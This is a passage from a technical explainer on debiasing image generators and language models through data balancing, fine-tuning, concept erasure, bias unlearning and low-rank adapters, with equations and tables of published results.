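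Race and ethnicity are much harder to label. The classifier marked more than half of the people as unclear. On a sample of 648 pictures, its agreement with human labels was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two human annotators agreed only slightly more, at 0.65. A better classifier can't fix this, because people don't agree on the correct labels.

Someone also has to decide which associations to balance. Balancing the data across a list of jobs would not affect the link between ethnicity and crime. In LAION-400M, people the classifier labelled Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related captions about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict.

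Balancing two attributes separately can leave their combinations unbalanced. Suppose a dataset shows 100 engineers, of whom 50 are Black men and 50 are white women. Half are women and half are Black, but none are Black women. M4 could treat each combination as its own group, but this would add many more conditions. Two genders, seven ethnic categories and 62 jobs make 868 combinations. Many of those would contain few pictures or none, and weighting can't create missing pictures. Girrbach and colleagues could not draw conclusions about how racial bias passes from data to models, because too few of the category words appeared with people who were not white. Görge and colleagues handled one attribute at a time and list this as a limitation.

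The last obstacle is the compute needed to retrain. A typical model in *CLIP the Bias* took 1.3 days on 64 of Google's TPU chips, or about 2,000 chip-hours, and these were small models. Trials that use little compute can help a developer choose between versions of the data before a large run, but the association results suggest that the large run must also use the balanced data for most of its length, which is no longer possible for anyone who starts from a finished model.

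## Fine-tuning the model's own weights

Fine-tuning a pretrained model often takes only a few hundred or a few thousand steps, but it can have side effects. The weights that lead an image generator to draw engineers as men also help it draw faces, clothes and machinery, so a change meant to reduce the bias can affect all of these.

### The procedure

1. Choose a training signal, which determines what counts as less biased. It can be a set of balanced pictures, a list of stereotyped sentences to make less likely, or a penalty on the mix of people in the output.
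2. Choose which layers may change. Changing fewer layers limits the damage, but part of the bias may be in the layers that stay frozen.
3. Add a term that penalises changes to behaviour unrelated to the bias.
4. Test the model during training with prompts and quality tests that the training doesn't use. Stop when the bias reaches the target or quality starts to fall.

The program then minimises a sum of two losses:

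$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{bias}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights. The first loss falls as the bias shrinks, and the second rises as the model moves away from its original behaviour. The number λ sets how much the second counts. For language models, a common choice for the second loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on unrelated text:

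$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \sum_{x} P_{\text{new}}(x)\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

It is zero when the new model gives every possible next word the same probability as the old one.

If λ is too small, fine-tuning can reach the bias target by damaging the model. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on GPT-2 Large, a small language model, that removed the method's safeguards one at a time. With every safeguard in place, the model preferred a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one 93% of the time after 1,000 steps. Without the loss that keeps training it on acceptable sentences, the figure was 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. The damaged model's stereotype score was 47.6%, close to the ideal of 50%, so a bias test alone would not have revealed the damage. In an image generator, the equivalent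 would be distorted hands or the same few faces in every picture.

If λ is too large, the model stays fluent but keeps its biases. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) found in *Intrinsic Meets Extrinsic Fairness* that their KL term preserved stereotypes along with the rest of the model's original behaviour. They had tried to avoid this by calculating the term on TruthfulQA, a set of questions they considered free of bias, but TruthfulQA isn't designed to address socioeconomic bias.

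The stopping point also matters. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, the stereotype score kept falling during training. Without careful control, it would have fallen below 50%, indicating the opposite bias.

### Training on diverse images

The simplest way to reduce bias in an image generator by fine-tuning is to train it on pictures with the desired mix of people. The developer keeps the ordinary denoising loss and changes only the examples. Esposito and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion in 2023, using the synthetic pictures described earlier. The prompt determines who appears in a synthetic picture, so nobody has to find or label photographs of rare combinations of attributes. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) argues that such retraining is often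 expensive and adapts poorly to new tasks.

Synthetic pictures also carry over the depiction bias of the generator that made them. If a developer prompts for equal numbers of men and women engineers, but the generator shows the men working and the women posing, the new model will learn both the equal split and the difference in pose. The developer would have to balance activity and gaze in the training pictures as well as gender.

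Another option is to use a small set of real pictures. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2024) combines a large biased dataset with a small reference set that has the right mix, without requiring labels for individual pictures. A classifier estimates the probability $d$ that a picture comes from the reference set, and the picture gets the weight $d/(1-d)$.

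OpenAI used similar weights for DALL·E 2 and had to keep its classifier crude, because an accurate one would have made the weights useless. Kim and colleagues ran into a related problem. In one test on faces, their classifier was so confident that more than 75% of the biased pictures got weights below 0.01, so training hardly used them. Their solution was to show the classifier noisy pictures. Noise hides the details that reveal which set a picture came from, so the weights become less extreme and more accurate. Since a diffusion model trains on noisy pictures anyway, each picture can have a different weight at each noise level $t$:

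$$w_t(x_t) = \frac{d(x_t,t)}{1-d(x_t,t)}$$

The method also adds a correction, the gradient of $\log w_t$, to the training target, which moves the model's predictions away from the biased set and towards the reference set. On small pictures of animals and vehicles, the correction accounted for nearly all the improvement in FID. It alone lowered FID from 13.0 to 11.6, while the weights alone raised it to 13.3 and both together lowered it to 11.5.

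The next table shows a test with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs in which women without black hair are the largest group. The reference set had 8,140 pictures, 5% as many as the biased set, and the target share for each group was a quarter.

| Training method | Women, other hair | Men, other hair | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased pictures, no weights | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 3.55 |
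| Reference pictures only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 2.82 |
| One fixed weight per picture | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 2.43 |
| Weights that depend on noise | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 2.40 |

The noise-dependent weights reduced the imbalance, as measured by $D$, from about 23% to 9%. Using the reference pictures alone reduced it slightly further, to 8%, but gave a worse FID. The FID here compares each model's output with a balanced set of photographs, so it reflects balance as well as quality.

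Kim and colleagues trained those models from scratch on faces 64 pixels wide. They tried fine-tuning only once, on Stable Diffusion with about 50 reference pictures and the prompt "nurse". The original model drew only women in the published samples, and the fine-tuned one also drew men. They gave no counts and tested no other prompts, so the result shows that about 50 pictures can change the output for one word, but not how much they affect the output for others.

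### Erasing a concept

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, developed a way to remove a concept with no training pictures at all. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only a word for the concept, such as "nudity". The model being trained produces a partly denoised picture for that word. A frozen copy of the original then predicts the noise twice, once with the word $c$ and once without it. The difference between the two predictions represents what the word adds to the picture, and the training target points the opposite way:

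$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_0(x_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_0(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_0(x_t,t)\right]$$

After 1,000 steps, the new model steers away from nudity when the prompt requests it. ESD has no separate preservation loss, so limiting damage to other concepts depends on the strength η and the choice of layers.

Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers feed the words of the prompt into the denoising network. The ESD-x version changes only these layers and mostly affects prompts that name the concept, so it suits removing an artist's style. The ESD-u version changes the other layers and removes the concept whatever the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for removing nudity because the model also generates naked people when users haven't asked for them.

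They tested it with 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. A detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and in 134 after ESD-u. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered the training data strictly, produced 417. Stronger erasure removed more nudity but made ordinary objects harder for a classifier to recognise:

| Strength η | Nudity removed | Drop in object recognition | FID (original 14.5) |
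|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.7 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.3 |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | not reported |

The better FID at the lowest strength may only reflect the comparison photographs, which contain no nudity.

In experiments with objects, erasure was sometimes too broad and sometimes too narrow. Erasing "French horn" cut correct recognition of French horns from 99.6% to 0.4%, but it also cut recognition of nine unrelated objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" left 54.2% of the churches recognisable, because the model sometimes removed the crosses but kept the building. Erasing "nudity" could fail in the same way, by covering a woman's skin but keeping the suggestive pose.

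Gandikota and colleagues counted exposed body parts but did not compare how often the model sexualised women and men before and after erasure, and no published test of ESD appears to do so. Such a comparison would need matching prompts for women and men, and human raters, because a nudity detector misses clothed sexualisation. It should also count how many women the model still draws when prompts don't specify gender, because erasing nudity might make women rarer in its images, as OpenAI's data filter did.

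### Editing the attention weights directly

Some of the same researchers later developed Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which calculates new cross-attention weights instead of training them step by step. In a cross-attention layer, a matrix $W$ multiplies the list of numbers $c$ that represents a word in the prompt. The developer picks a set $E$ of words to edit, each with a desired output $v$, and a set $P$ of words whose output should stay the same. With $W_0$ as the original matrix, the new one minimises

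$$\sum_{i \in E}\lVert W c_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{j \in P}\lVert W c_j - W_0 c_j \rVert^2$$

This is the general objective again, with a bias term and a preservation term. Because both terms are squared errors, a single formula gives the exact minimum:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i c_i^{\top} + \lambda\sum_{j \in P} W_0 c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_i c_i^{\top} + \lambda\sum_{j \in P} c_j c_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

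To erase nudity, the developer sets the desired output for "nudity" to that of a harmless or empty phrase. To reduce gender bias, the developer moves the output for "doctor" slightly towards that for "woman", generates pictures, counts the women, and adjusts the size of the shift until the share of women meets the target. The edit makes more of the random starting points lead to a woman, without setting the gender of each picture.

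UCE can edit many words at once, but someone has to list them. A word in neither set may change unintentionally if its embedding resembles that of an edited word. As with ESD, no published study appears to measure whether UCE makes the sexualisation of women and men more equal or only reduces nudity.

### Current generators

Newer image generators also need debiasing. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that FLUX.1's pictures skew heavily towards white people and also towards men. But ESD and UCE were designed for the U-Net, the network in older versions of Stable Diffusion. *FairFlow* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 use a multimodal diffusion transformer instead. In a U-Net, the text influences the picture, but the numbers representing the text stay the same from layer to layer. In the newer networks, text and picture change each other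 in every layer. UCE's formula assumes fixed numbers for each word, so it doesn't carry over directly.

Choosing layers is therefore harder, but Chen and colleagues offer a way to do it. They ran two prompts from the same starting noise and copied the output of one layer at a time from the second run into the first. Only a few layers had a strong influence, meaning that copying their output made the first picture resemble the second. Chen and colleagues then added a correction at those layers during generation, keeping the weights frozen. A developer could use the same test to decide which layers to fine-tune, though the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

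Much recent work avoids changing the model's weights. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt in FLUX.1-dev, and *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) does something similar in Stable Diffusion 2.1. Chen and colleagues give two practical reasons for this approach: fine-tuning a large model is expensive, and a company with several fairness targets has to train and store a separate version for each. Low-rank adapters reduce both problems.

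### Prompts that already name a group

Fine-tuning a model on pictures of nurses, half of them men, doesn't teach it when the equal split should apply. The model may then generate men more often in every picture involving nurses, including pictures for "a female nurse" or "a ward in a convent hospital in 1850". Chen and colleagues note that the backlash over Gemini's historical pictures led Google to temporarily stop it from generating people. Fine-tuning may not have caused those pictures, but a fine-tuned model can make the same kind of mistake.

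One remedy is for the preservation loss to include prompts that specify a gender, an ethnicity or a historical setting, so that training penalises any change in who appears in response to them. The held-out tests should also include such prompts, and jobs that were not used in training.

A model that passes these tests may still have its depiction bias. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and weight editing are usually meant to change who appears, not how the model depicts a person whose gender the prompt specifies.

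### Unlearning stereotypes in language models

For language models, the training signal can be pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not. BiasUnlearn, the method of Liu and colleagues, makes the stereotyped sentences less likely, keeps training on the others, and uses a KL term on unrelated text. It trains low-rank adapters, but the same losses would work with all the weights. The loss for a stereotyped text $y$ in context $x$ is

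$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

As the new model's probability falls far below the old one's, $r$ approaches zero and the updates that lower the probability shrink. The constant β controls how quickly this happens. The older approach, gradient ascent, maximises the model's error on the unwanted text. Its updates don't shrink in this way, so it can ruin the model.

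Liu and colleagues use two further safeguards to prevent overshoot. They mix some anti-stereotyped sentences into the set to forget, so that the two kinds of sentence partly cancel out. If the stereotype score for one type of bias, such as religion, falls below 50% on a development set, the program swaps the two sets for that bias and continues.

Training used one part of StereoSet, and testing used another part and CrowS-Pairs. The table gives the percentage of stereotyped choices, where 50% is ideal. "CDA" here means fine-tuning on StereoSet's anti-stereotyped sentences, which is narrower than swapping words throughout a training set.

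| Test | Llama 3 8B, original | CDA | BiasUnlearn | Mistral 7B, original | CDA | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, all | 67.7 | 55.2 | 51.7 | 65.2 | 47.6 | 49.9 |
| StereoSet, gender | 75.3 | 69.1 | 54.7 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 51.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 60.3 | 40.1 | 49.6 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 74.3 | 51.4 | 52.4 | 69.5 | 71.4 | 51.4 |

CDA failed in two typical ways. After CDA, Llama still strongly preferred gender stereotypes on StereoSet but preferred the opposite on CrowS-Pairs, so whether an auditor called the training too weak or too strong would depend on the test. In Mistral, CDA worked only on sentences like those used in training. It pushed the overall StereoSet score slightly past the target but left religious bias on CrowS-Pairs as high as before.

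BiasUnlearn scored close to 50% on both benchmarks and lowered StereoSet's measure of language ability by only 0.4 points for Llama and 1.4 for Mistral. Results on two benchmarks are better evidence than results on one, but neither benchmark measures what a model does when someone uses it to make a decision.

### From stereotypes to decisions

Arzaghi and colleagues tested that next step. They asked three language models questions such as "Who are wealthy?" and trained them to give "men" and "women" equal probability. Besides unlearning the stereotyped answer and learning the other one, they added a loss for the squared gap between the two:

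$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(P(\text{stereotyped}) - P(\text{other})\right)^2\right]$$

Without it, training could reverse the bias completely, because the models learned the new answer more easily than they unlearned the old one. Even with it, some preferences reversed. The table shows the average share of probability the models gave each stereotyped answer.

| Model | "Women" for poverty, before | After | "Men" for wealth, before | After |
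|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 53% | 57% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 81% | 45% | 38% | 58% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 71% | 49% | 51% | 57% |

After fine-tuning, Gemma associated wealth with men instead of women, and Phi-3, which had been almost balanced on wealth, became less balanced. The paper reports that Phi-3's wealth gap fell from 0.358 to 0.144, but the 0.358 doesn't match the paper's own averages, which differed by only 0.012 before fine-tuning.

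The team then used the models to predict employment, income above $50,000 and creditworthiness from personal records. In one setup, they fed the frozen model's internal representation of each record into a simple classifier, and in the other they fine-tuned the model to answer yes or no. They compared unlearning with CDA, which here meant adding a copy of each training record with the person's sex changed. The table shows the difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions for Llama 3.1, in percentage points.

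| Task and setup | No mitigation | CDA | Unlearning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, frozen model | 8.4 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Employment, fine-tuned model | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Income, frozen model | 30.2 | 29.1 | 29.9 | 28.8 |
| Income, fine-tuned model | 30.8 | 30.8 | 30.3 | 30.6 |
| Credit, frozen model | 7.9 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 1.7 |
| Credit, fine-tuned model | 5.0 | 4.3 | 11.8 | 11.4 |

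Arzaghi and colleagues highlight an 82% improvement for employment, where adding unlearning to CDA cut the gap from 8.0 to 1.4 points. Unlearning alone reduced that gap only from 8.4 to 7.1. The income gap hardly changed under any method, probably because the classifier learns the difference from the income records themselves, regardless of what the language model associates with wealth. For credit, unlearning more than doubled the gap in the fine-tuned model, though that dataset is small and the results vary. CDA nearly closed the credit gap in the frozen setup but reduced accuracy from 80% to 71%.

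A large change in what a model associates with men and women can therefore have little effect on its decisions. A developer who cares about those decisions should include decision tasks in the held-out tests.

### What ordinary post-training does to bias

Companies fine-tune almost every language model before release to make it follow instructions, and this can change its biases even when nobody intends it to. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models before and after this post-training. Each model read a job advert and two applicants' profiles and chose one applicant to interview. The researchers varied the name on one profile to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation year to suggest someone under 35 or over 45. Each model made 121,600 choices across 76 occupations.

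Before post-training, Gemma 3 chose applicants with Black-sounding names 7.1 points less often than those with white-sounding names. Afterwards, the gap was 0.2 points. Granite 4's racial gap went from 6.5 points against Black applicants to 1.0 in their favour. Nemotron Nano 3's preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Across the other models, there was no consistent change in racial bias and only a small shift towards women.

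Age bias changed more consistently. It shifted against older applicants in eight of the ten models, and by an average of 3.6 points across all ten. Granite 4 went from no age gap to choosing older applicants 10 points less often than younger ones, so its post-training would have looked successful in an audit that covered only race and gender.

The models also agreed with each other more after post-training. The share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models tended to reject rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of that increase came from greater agreement about qualifications, but the share was higher for older applicants (about 20%) than for younger ones (14.5%).

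Comparisons of published Olmo 3 snapshots traced the model's rise in age bias to supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. That stage also did the most to improve the model's choice of qualified applicants, so leaving it out would be a poor solution. A developer could instead add pairs of applicants who differ only in age to the training examples, then test again for race and gender bias. These experiments did not test debiasing, so they don't show what a treatment aimed at age would do.

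## Low-rank adapters on frozen weights

Training a low-rank adapter leaves the original weights unchanged. Whether the bias in those weights survives depends on what the model computes with the adapter in place.

### How an adapter works

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers $x$, by a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. An adapter leaves $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns:

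$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The number $r$ is the rank. The constant $\alpha$ sets the adapter's strength, and dividing by $r$ keeps the change roughly the same size when a developer tries a different rank. Since $B$ can absorb the factor $\alpha/r$, the formula often appears as $W + BA$.

Training starts with small random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product is then zero, so the model behaves exactly as it did before. If $G$ is the gradient of the error with respect to $W'$, the gradients for the two matrices are, apart from the constant factor,

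$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = GA^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = B^{\top}G$$

In the first step only $B$ changes, because the gradient for $A$ contains $B$, which is still zero. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change.

A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ have 4,096 × 8 numbers each, or 65,536 together, which is 0.4% of the full matrix. The saving shrinks as the rank rises, and at rank 2,048 the adapter is as large as the matrix. Adapters mainly save memory, because the training program has to store a gradient for every number it trains. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* that the gradients alone would take 130 GB for Llama-2 70B.

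After training, the developer can keep the adapter as a separate file and switch it on or off for each request, or merge it by calculating $W + BA$ once and storing the result. A merged model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed. Subtracting $BA$ restores the original, apart from small rounding errors.

### Can an adapter remove a bias?

With the adapter switched on, the layer's output is

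$$Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x$$

A fully fine-tuned layer computes $(W + \Delta W)x$. If $BA$ equals $\Delta W$, the adapted layer gives the same output for every input. Freezing $W$ therefore doesn't prevent an adapter from removing a bias, but the adapter's rank can, because $BA$ can only make changes of rank $r$ or less.

Some useful changes need very little rank. Suppose that one direction $v$ in the layer's input, with length 1, distinguishes women from men. The amount of $v$ in an input $x$ is $v^{\top}x$. Removing that part before the layer uses the input gives

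$$W(x - v\,v^{\top}x) = Wx - (Wv)(v^{\top}x) = \left(W - (Wv)v^{\top}\right)x$$

The necessary change is $-(Wv)v^{\top}$, a single column multiplied by a single row, which has rank 1. An adapter with $B = -Wv$ and $A = v^{\top}$ makes it exactly. The two-dimensional case is easy to check. With $v$ as the first coordinate,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W - (Wv)v^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

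The first coordinate no longer affects the output, and the second has the same effect as before. In a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this adapter would contain 8,192 numbers.

Bias in a real model may involve more than one direction. A model can infer gender from names, clothes and hobbies as well as from pronouns, and each of these may have its own direction. The change above also affects only one layer. Most current models carry a copy of each layer's input forward to later layers, so those layers could still use $v$ unless they had adapters too.

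Deleting the direction completely would also remove too much, because the model still has to follow prompts that name a gender. It should ignore the link between gender and nursing only when the prompt doesn't specify a gender. Learning to do this is harder than deleting a direction and may need a higher rank.

If the ideal change has a higher rank than the adapter, the adapter can only approximate it. Let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be the sizes of the separate directions in $\Delta W$ (its singular values). The best possible adapter of rank $r$ then leaves an error of

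$$\lVert \Delta W - BA \rVert^2 = \sum_{i > r} \sigma_i^2$$

If three directions account for nearly all of the change, a rank-4 adapter is more than enough. By this measure, a rank-8 adapter captures 8% of a change spread evenly over 100 directions.

Freezing leaves the original weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run them without the adapter. Merging the adapter into the weights makes this less convenient, but if the original weights are public, people can still download them, as they can after full fine-tuning. A company that keeps all the weights on its own servers can control which version people use, whichever method it chose.

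### A fairness adapter for Stable Diffusion

The best-documented adapter for bias in an image generator comes from Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*. They trained a rank-50 adapter on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and left the denoising network unchanged. The model generates a batch of pictures for a prompt about a job, and a classifier estimates the gender or race of each face. The "distributional alignment loss" then decides which pictures should change:

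1. Draw a random label for each picture from the target distribution. For an equal split between women and men, this is like tossing a coin for each picture.
2. Assign the labels so that the pictures have to change as little as possible in total. If the draw contains ten "woman" labels, they go to the ten faces that the classifier rates most female.
3. Average over all possible draws, or over many random ones. Each picture's most frequent label becomes its target, and the frequency of that label is the confidence.
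4. Train the model to move each picture towards its target, leaving out pictures with low confidence.

For a batch of $N$ pictures, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,c_i \ge C}\log h_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the target for picture $x_i$, $h_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability the classifier assigns to that target, and $c_i$ is the confidence. The sum includes only pictures whose confidence reaches the threshold $C$. A picture in the sum adds more to the loss when the classifier assigns its target a lower probability.

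The gender experiment used batches of 24 and a threshold of 0.8. With these settings, the ten faces rated most female get the target "woman", the ten rated least female get "man", and the middle four have no effect on this loss. If a batch shows 22 men and 2 women, training pushes eight of the men towards looking like women.

Two preservation terms limit the side effects. One compares each picture with the original model's picture from the same noise, and the other keeps faces close to real photographs. The first term is strongest for pictures that already show the target group, so training mostly changes the other pictures.

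The loss depends on the finished picture, so training has to work out how each of about 20 denoising steps affected it. The exact calculation multiplies the effects of the steps together, and the result becomes so large and erratic that a test run made no progress in 1,000 updates. Shen and colleagues instead treat the noisy picture at each step as fixed and add up the separate effects. This works, but each adapter took about 48 hours to train on eight A100 GPUs because the program has to generate new pictures for every update.

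### Results by gender and race

Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others with separate classifiers. Their bias score is the difference in frequency between two groups, averaged over all pairs of groups. For gender, 0 means an equal split and 1 means every picture shows the same gender. The table also includes Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which calculates new attention weights directly.

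| Version of the model | Gender | Race | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| UCE, for gender | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Adapter, for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Adapter, for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Adapter, for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

A gender score of 0.67 corresponds to a typical split of about 84% to 16%, and 0.23 to about 62% to 38%. Some of the remaining gap is due to chance, since even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.10 with 60 pictures per job. The comparison with UCE is uneven because UCE's edit covered only 37 occupations, while the adapter's training covered 1,000.

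The adapter for race made gender bias slightly worse. The adapter for both gender and race also reduced the share of people who looked older than about 40, from 20% to 15%. When Shen and colleagues added a target of 25% for this older group, its share rose to 24.8% and the scores for gender and race stayed about the same. A developer should test attributes that the loss doesn't include, and can add them to the loss if their results get worse.

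The race results depend on broad categories. The classifiers had trouble separating some groups, so the team combined white, Middle Eastern and Latino faces into one category with a target of 25%. A model could therefore meet that target without generating any Latino faces.

The effect was weaker for prompts that didn't follow the training pattern. On 40 captions from a web dataset, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting", the adapter for both gender and race reduced the racial bias score only from 0.39 to 0.30. Gender bias was 0.32, twice as high as on the standard prompts.

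### Which part of the generator to train

Shen and colleagues also compared different parts of the model, for gender only:

| Part trained | Gender bias |
|---|---|
| None (original) | 0.67 |
| Five artificial words added to the prompt | 0.24 |
| Text encoder, rank-50 adapter | 0.23 |
| Denoising network, rank-50 adapter | 0.22 |
| Text encoder and denoising network | 0.17 |

The artificial words are lists of numbers that the training program adjusts directly, and five of them contain fewer than 4,000 numbers in total. They worked almost as well as an adapter, which suggests that shifting the balance of women and men for this kind of prompt is a fairly simple change.

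Training both parts gave the lowest score, but the score is misleading. Adapters on the denoising network sometimes damaged skin texture. They also produced faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and the lead author saw as the other. The model had partly learned to produce faces that the classifier mislabels, which is a risk for any method that uses a classifier as its training signal. Shen and colleagues recommend training the text encoder or the added words.

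With the text-encoder adapter, the pictures matched their prompts as well as before, as measured by CLIP. The lead author also compared pictures for 19 prompts written by real users. Most were close to the originals, but some faces looked less natural, some cartoons were noisier, and Snoop Dogg was harder to recognise. This is one person's view of a small sample. A prompt for a painting of a woman still produced women, and more of them were Asian, but there was no similar increase in Black or Indian women.

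The main prompts were only for "the face of" a person, so the experiment doesn't test whether the pictures show women posing and men working, or how much skin they show. The best part of the model to adapt may also differ in newer generators, whose text encoders are much larger.

### Subtracting an adapter that recognises gender

A more recent method uses one adapter to control what another learns. Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*, tested this on a small image classifier with two datasets of faces. An auditor has pictures labelled with a sensitive attribute such as gender, while the developer has pictures labelled only for the task. The auditor trains an adapter to recognise the sensitive attribute, then gives the developer the adapter but not the data.

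The simplest use of the auditor's adapter is to subtract it from the model before training on the task, but this gave no clear benefit. A likely reason is that the adapter contains what training added to the model's ability to recognise gender, so subtracting it doesn't remove the information already in the frozen weights.

A penalty on overlap between the two adapters consistently reduced bias while maintaining or improving performance on the task. The published formula presumably contains a misprint, because it pushes the product of the two adapters' matrices towards the identity matrix, which would make the adapters more alike. Keeping them at right angles requires a product of zero.

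These were classifiers, which label pictures but don't draw them. The results may not carry over to a generator.

### Adapters on OPT and LLaMA

*A Trip Towards Fairness* (Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2023) trained adapters for the OPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families of language models. The training sentences came from PANDA, a set of 98,000 pairs in which people had rewritten references to gender, ethnicity and age. The adapters changed only the attention matrices and amounted to less than 0.5% of each model's parameters. The table shows the percentage of stereotyped choices on StereoSet for OPT, where 50% is ideal.

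| Model | All, before | After | Gender, before | After | Race, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M | 62.8 | 61.9 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 61.7 | 59.7 |
| OPT 1.3B | 66.0 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.0 | 63.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | 66.8 | 64.3 | 69.6 | 68.1 | 67.0 | 62.4 |
| OPT 6.7B | 66.8 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 63.3 |

The improvement is small, averaging 1.8 points. Ranaldi and colleagues report a gain of 4.12 on a scale that doubles every difference, but their own table gives an average of about 3.6 on that scale. LLaMA 7B improved by only 0.6 points, and BLOOM, which was less biased to begin with, hardly changed.

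Scores on a set of language-understanding tasks stayed about the same for OPT and LLaMA. The study had no control model trained on ordinary text, and in the experiment by Görge and colleagues, such training alone lowered a stereotype score by almost four points. The rewritten sentences may therefore account for little of any reduction in bias.

Adapters can be strong enough for this job. BiasUnlearn also trains low-rank adapters, and it brought Llama 3 8B close to 50% on StereoSet, though with training examples from the same benchmark. It trains the model directly against stereotyped sentences, while Ranaldi and colleagues used the ordinary next-word loss and relied on the training text to reduce bias.

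### Adapters against full fine-tuning

None of these experiments compares an adapter with full fine-tuning on the same data. Three other studies do, and they seem to disagree.

Das, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs*, found that adapters leave more of the original model's toxicity in place than full fine-tuning does. They had Llama-2 7B and OPT 1.3B complete sentences about people of different genders and sexual orientations. They used another language model, Tulu V1 7B, to identify the toxic completions and write five positive alternatives for each. They then trained the original models on these alternatives, using either adapters of ranks 2 to 64 or full fine-tuning.

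Full fine-tuning removed most of the toxic completions. Adapters with low ranks kept most of them, and those with higher ranks came closer to full fine-tuning. The paper shows these toxicity results only as charts. For the prompt "she should work as a", OPT with a rank-2 adapter predicted almost the same words as the original model, with similar confidence.

Das and colleagues also report that adapters widen gaps in accuracy between "majority" and "minority" groups. The groups in that experiment are positive and negative reviews, so it tests unbalanced classes, not social bias. Adapters also don't widen the gap consistently. In one setting, GPT-2's gap on short movie-review sentences was 8.8 points with full fine-tuning and 14.2 to 19.5 with adapters, while OPT 1.3B's was 7.4 with full fine-tuning and 6.9 to 7.7 with adapters.

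Ding and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage for adapters. They trained two image models and two language models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, on tasks such as detecting hate speech, classifying faces and translating from Turkish. They compared accuracy and error rates between groups. In some cases the adapter was less fair. For example, on a small image model it estimated Black people's ages less accurately, but the difference disappeared with a stronger model. Changing the rank made little difference to fairness as long as it was high enough for the task.

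One test shows a possible advantage of adapters. Turkish pronouns don't indicate gender, so a translator into English has to choose "he" or "she". When the training translations followed gender stereotypes, Llama-2 picked up less of the bias with an adapter than with full fine-tuning.

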